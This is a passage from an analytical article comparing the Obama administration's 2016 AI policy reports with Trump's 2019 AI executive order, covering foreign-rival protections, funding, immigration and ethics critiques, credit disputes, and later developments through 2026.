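The last of the 23 recommendations was that the government complete a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with international humanitarian law. Officials from several agencies were already discussing one. A 2012 Defense Department directive required senior officials to approve any weapon that could select and attack people without human control, before development and again before use in the field.

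The order does not mention weapons, and no single government-wide policy seems to have followed. The Defense Department handled the subject separately. Its strategy, published the day after the order, listed "leading in military ethics and AI safety" among five main lines of action. The department kept its 2012 directive throughout Trump's first term and revised it in January 2023, under Biden. The directive applies only to that department, so it does not fulfill recommendation 23.

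### Protection against foreign rivals

The main addition in the White House's 2019 order was the aim of keeping "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" from acquiring American AI. This aim is part of one principle and one objective, and section 8 is entirely about it.

The order does not specify what the action plan under section 8 should contain. But the plan was to bind every agency that had received the companion memorandum, *Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies*, even in its work under the rest of the order. So the plan could have limited the data those agencies opened to researchers under section 5, or the foreign partners they worked with.

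Mayer Brown read the order as an implicit response to China, although the order names no country. That reading is plausible because the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy had already called China a "strategic competitor."

The 2016 policy report was much more cooperative. Recommendation 20 called for a government-wide strategy on international engagement, and recommendation 21 for closer work with foreign governments, companies and universities to share information and collaborate on research. The National Science and Technology Council suggested that countries could use AI together on problems such as climate change and wildlife trafficking. The report listed talks with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy.

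The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. China was not on that list in 2016 either, and the same passage includes American leadership and economic competitiveness among the goals of diplomacy. The subcommittee wanted to monitor AI abroad partly for early warning of changes that might affect American policy. It also wanted the government to control the spread of autonomous weapons.

Trump's order still encourages cooperation with "foreign partners and allies." Section 4 directs research agencies to look for joint projects that would benefit all sides. In May 2019 the United States joined other OECD members in adopting principles for trustworthy AI. But the order divides foreign countries into partners and rivals, while the 2016 recommendations mostly treat them as possible collaborators.

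The government had started to restrict rivals' access before the order. In August 2018 Congress expanded the government's power to review foreign investments in American technology companies, and that November the Commerce Department asked for comments on export controls for emerging technologies, including AI. These measures could continue without section 8. The order added protection to the national AI strategy, so research agencies and the national security adviser were now working under the same document.

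## How did commentators judge the shift?

Most people who commented on the order in February 2019 approved of its aims but complained that it provided no money. Critics also said Trump had ignored AI for the previous two years, and some later accused his staff of taking credit for Obama's work.

The 2016 reports had critics too. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, complained in *What's Missing From the White House's Reports on AI?* (2016) that Obama's staff had paid too little attention to entrepreneurs. The policy report called the private sector "the main engine of progress on AI" but immediately warned that the country was investing too little in basic research. The forum thought this overlooked that computing had become much cheaper and that most of the effort was now going into products companies could sell. It wanted the government to remove rules that kept such products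 off the market, though it was glad Obama hadn't called for broad regulation. Trump's order emphasized reducing barriers, which was closer to what the forum wanted.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that campaigns for openness about how algorithms make decisions, raised no objections to the Obama reports in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It quoted a passage calling for AI systems to be "open, transparent, and understandable."

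### Did the White House neglect AI in 2017 and 2018?

Critics began to complain of neglect when Mnuchin predicted in March 2017 that AI would not threaten jobs for decades. Amy Webb, a futurist, called the prediction "dangerously ignorant" in the Los Angeles Times (2017) and thought it typical of an administration that rejected evidence on other subjects. Mnuchin took the remark back two months later, but the complaints continued.

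In *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, Metz (2018) reported for the New York Times that experts thought the Trump White House had done little to follow up the 2016 reports. In July 2017 China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Elsa Kania, who helped translate the plan, thought Obama's reports had prompted it. Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, said people were "still waiting on the White House to provide some direction." Jack Clark, then in charge of policy at OpenAI, said the country had no "central national strategy." Thomas Kalil, who had led OSTP's technology and innovation division under Obama, said the administration was going "in precisely the wrong direction." The administration's 2018 budget proposed cutting government research funding by 15 percent.

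Kratsios told Metz that AI had been a priority "since Day 1." He said that many of his staff were working on it and that he met with the committee Obama had set up. He thought most AI policy happened in the agencies, and that the White House's role was to convene and coordinate them.

Some critics were conservatives. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Trump is MIA on AI* in The Week on the day of the May 2018 summit. He noted that Trump did not seem to have mentioned AI in public as president, and suggested that officials "dig up" Obama's 2016 plan without telling Trump where the ideas came from.

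Kratsios was right that the 2016 work had not lapsed. Obama's subcommittee was still meeting, and the research budget guidance of August 2017 had prioritized machine learning. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 also named AI as critical to growth and security, although C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI?* (2018) found it unclear how the administration planned to advance AI.

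But the critics mostly wanted leadership from the White House, and they had the better case on that point. In February 2018 OSTP had no director and four other vacant senior posts. The Senate did not confirm a director until January 2019. Nothing the administration published in its first year was comparable to the 2016 reports.

The budget figures are inconclusive. Congress did not adopt the cut that Kalil objected to. The administration told Metz that AI spending had reached $3 billion in 2017, up from about $1 billion in 2015, but conceded that the two figures weren't comparable, because it wasn't certain how Obama's staff had calculated theirs. It later claimed that spending had grown 40 percent since 2015, which would put the total at only about half of that $3 billion.

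### Right aims, no money

Supporters valued the order mainly because it came from the president. In the Center for a New American Security's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), Gregory Allen said that the order formalized AI as a national priority in the coming budget request. His colleague Kara Frederick found it "slim on the details, but that's okay," because she thought it was useful as a signal of where the country should invest. Jim Baker, a former FBI general counsel, argued in *President Trump's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that executive orders can focus officials in ways that presidential tweets cannot, as long as the White House keeps up the pressure.

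Most of the complaints were about money. American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) called the order "an important first step" but noted that it did not raise total research spending, which Obama had wanted to do. *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money* (Vanian, 2019) contrasted the order with France's promise of nearly $1.85 billion by 2022 and Britain's of $1.3 billion. In Brookings' *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order*, Darrell West predicted that without more funding the initiative "likely will fall flat."

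West also compared $1.1 billion of American spending with $150 billion that he said China was committing over the next decade. That comparison is misleading because, according to both Vanian and Metz, $150 billion was the size China wanted its AI industry to reach by 2030, not a government budget. The American figure also covered only unclassified federal research spending in a single year, 2015. Chinese local governments had promised billions of dollars, but Metz found it unclear how much China was spending in total.

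Baker pointed out that an executive order could not have supplied the money anyway. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, went further in JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI* (2019). He called the order "mostly rhetoric" because agencies answer to the laws that created them and a president generally cannot force them to adopt particular policies. This view was too pessimistic about the order's smaller tasks, since NIST delivered its standards plan on time and OMB eventually issued its memorandum.

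Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, made a fairer criticism. He welcomed the order but told reporters that Trump should ask Congress for significantly more research money instead of moving existing funds around. A year later Trump did ask, with a 2021 budget that proposed to double non-defense AI research over two years, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). But the same budget would have cut the National Science Foundation's total funding by more than 6 percent. Paul Scharre of CNAS had warned against this in 2019, saying that "cannibalizing other science funding" would harm American competitiveness.

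The American Action Forum suggested that the government might be spending about the right amount on research but on the wrong mix of technologies. If so, telling agencies to prioritize AI within their existing budgets was a sensible start.

The lack of detail also drew criticism. Kate Crawford, co-director of New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the Associated Press, "You basically need a detailed plan or it's going to run off the road" (*Trump to call for investment in artificial intelligence*, The Western Journal). Jason Furman, who had chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told Technology Review that the initiative had "all of the right elements" but was "not self-executing."

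The order was more specific than these remarks suggest. Cornillie, in *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*, counted 11 directives with deadlines of 90 to 180 days. But some restated existing policies, and the order set no long-term milestones for judging success. An agency could meet every deadline by producing documents that didn't show whether American AI had improved.

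### Immigration

Several critics thought the order's worst omission was immigration. Seamans called immigration "critical to retaining the U.S. lead in AI" in *Trump's American AI Initiative Missed an Opportunity to Address Immigration*. Calo could not think of a serious engineering department without many foreign students and staff, and he took the order's preference for American citizens as a sign that the administration was out of touch with universities. CNAS's *America Desperately Needs AI Talent, Immigrants Included* made the same complaint in December 2019.

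After Biden's election in 2020, Furman told Will Knight of WIRED that immigration policy had been "a disaster" for four years and that changing it should be Biden's most important AI policy. He said the Trump administration had discouraged foreign students, made hiring skilled workers on H-1B visas less attractive to companies, and made it harder for those workers' spouses to take jobs.

The 2016 documents also contained little about immigration. Metz listed recruiting foreign experts among the ways Obama's staff had suggested to enlarge the research workforce, but none of the policy report's 23 recommendations concerns immigration. The change Furman described came mostly through visa policy, so comparing only the AI documents would miss most of it.

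### Ethics and civil rights

Crawford welcomed the administration's plans to speed up research and regulate AI sector by sector, but said it must also take the ethical problems seriously. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, objected to what he called a "laissez-faire approach," according to The Washington Times (2019).

The lawyers were more specific. Calo appreciated the order's "repeated nods to civil liberties and privacy," but wanted new rules on what governments buy. He thought no government should buy an AI system unless it understood how the system worked and people could audit and challenge the system's decisions. Baker worried that agencies would interpret privacy law too narrowly when releasing large amounts of data, and wanted the attorney general to have a central role in checking them.

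The text of the order supports the critics more on fairness than on privacy, because it gave agencies duties on privacy but did not require them to test their own systems for fairness.

EPIC was kinder to the research plan. In *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), it credited the 2019 update with stressing ethics, safety and technical standards, and noted that public comments had called for fairness, accountability and transparency. EPIC had also asked the government to adopt a set of principles called the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence. The three strategies EPIC singled out all date from 2016, so much of its praise was for work that Trump's officials had kept rather than added.

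Furman told Knight that Trump's officials had put AI innovation "front and center," where he thought it belonged, and had understood that AI needs public trust. But he said they "didn't focus nearly as much" on bias.

### Did Trump's officials hide their debt to Obama?

O'Reilly's *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, a chapter of *At the Speed of Irrelevance*, makes the strongest accusation. It argues that the American AI plan "is essentially the 2016 plan" because seven of the eight strategies in the 2019 update came from 2016. It also suggests that OSTP kept Trump from finding out what Obama had done, which left him free to claim a series of firsts.

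The writers are right about the research plan, but American AI policy also included the order's provisions on regulation and foreign rivals, which have no real counterpart in the seven strategies. The charge of concealment is weaker, because the government openly asked the public in 2018 how to revise the 2016 plan and then reprinted most of it. The wording of OSTP's later publications, which the writers cite, also cannot show what Trump himself knew.

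However, those publications left Obama out. In its 2020 report on the order's first year, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that the administration had updated "its" research plan, which the Obama administration had first issued in 2016. Kratsios signed the covering letter with Lynne Parker, who had co-led the 2016 task force.

In the same letter they claimed that no earlier president had chosen to "name artificial intelligence as an Administration R&D priority," as Trump did in 2017. The book answers with the White House's announcement of a series of AI activities on 3 May 2016. This is a poor counterexample because the announcement was about workshops and public discussion. Recommendation 13 of the policy report is a better one because it asked the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research.

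The claim can be true only if "name" means listing AI in the White House's guidance to agencies on their research budgets. The August 2017 guidance did that, if machine learning and autonomous systems count as AI. On any looser meaning, Obama's administration was the first to name AI.

In January 2021 the White House also claimed that Trump had issued "the first ever national AI strategy." It wasn't the first in the world, because 18 countries had launched strategies by the time he signed the order. It probably wasn't the first in the United States either. The 2016 research plan was titled a national strategic plan, and Cornillie wrote that the Obama administration had issued "its own AI strategy" that October.

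The claim is defensible if a strategy has to be a presidential directive that covers research, data, regulation, training and security together. Clark's 2018 complaint that there was no central strategy gives the claim some support. But a definition strict enough to exclude Obama's plans might also exclude Trump's order, which several experts would not have counted as a strategy. After reading the order, Scharre said the next step was "to craft a strategy," and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, told CNAS that the government's AI efforts were still largely separate.

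The White House made its claim while celebrating the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which wrote much of the order into law. It cited the act as proof of strong support from both parties. The act had passed as part of a defense bill that Trump vetoed over unrelated matters, and both houses of Congress then overrode the veto.

### Judgments since 2025

Recent analysts have found much common ground between the parties on AI, but they rarely describe 2016 to 2019 as a period of agreement, and most start their comparisons later.

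Trump began his second term on 20 January 2025 by revoking Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. According to notes in the U.S. Code, he did this in Executive Order 14148, which also canceled many other Biden directives. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and requires officials to find and undo any actions under Biden's order that conflict with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025).

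Trump had less to revoke in 2019 because the 2016 reports only gave advice, whereas Biden's later order placed some requirements on companies.

Commentators disagreed about whether the revocation was a change of course. A writer at AEI thought it was consistent with Trump's first-term approach. In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order* (Center for American Progress), Nelson, who had led OSTP under Biden, accused Trump of creating chaos "again." Kratsios, by then OSTP's director, told Fox News that the first Trump White House had "redefined national tech policy." That claim is hard to reconcile with the research plan he had signed in 2019, most of which came from Obama's staff.

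Box, in *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, saw "overlapping, bipartisan interests" in policy since 2017, especially in building up American AI capabilities, so she expected some of Biden's measures to survive. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* reached a similar conclusion about the July 2025 plan, citing export controls, data centers and computing power for researchers. It found that Biden and Trump differed mainly in how they handled risk. Neither analysis covers 2016. ITIF comes closest to judging the whole period when it describes how the research plan passed through three administrations, but that description applies only to research.

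Criticism over immigration has also returned. Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* noted that the January 2025 order, like the 2019 order, did nothing to loosen immigration restrictions. A Lawfare writer found that the second administration still did not treat attracting foreign AI researchers as a strategic priority.

By 2026 commentators were also writing about disagreements within Trump's administration. That year he signed an order that lets AI companies voluntarily accept more government oversight. The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?* described the order as a shift in the White House's attitude. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* called it a likely compromise between officials worried about cyberattacks and others who feared that regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead over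 China.
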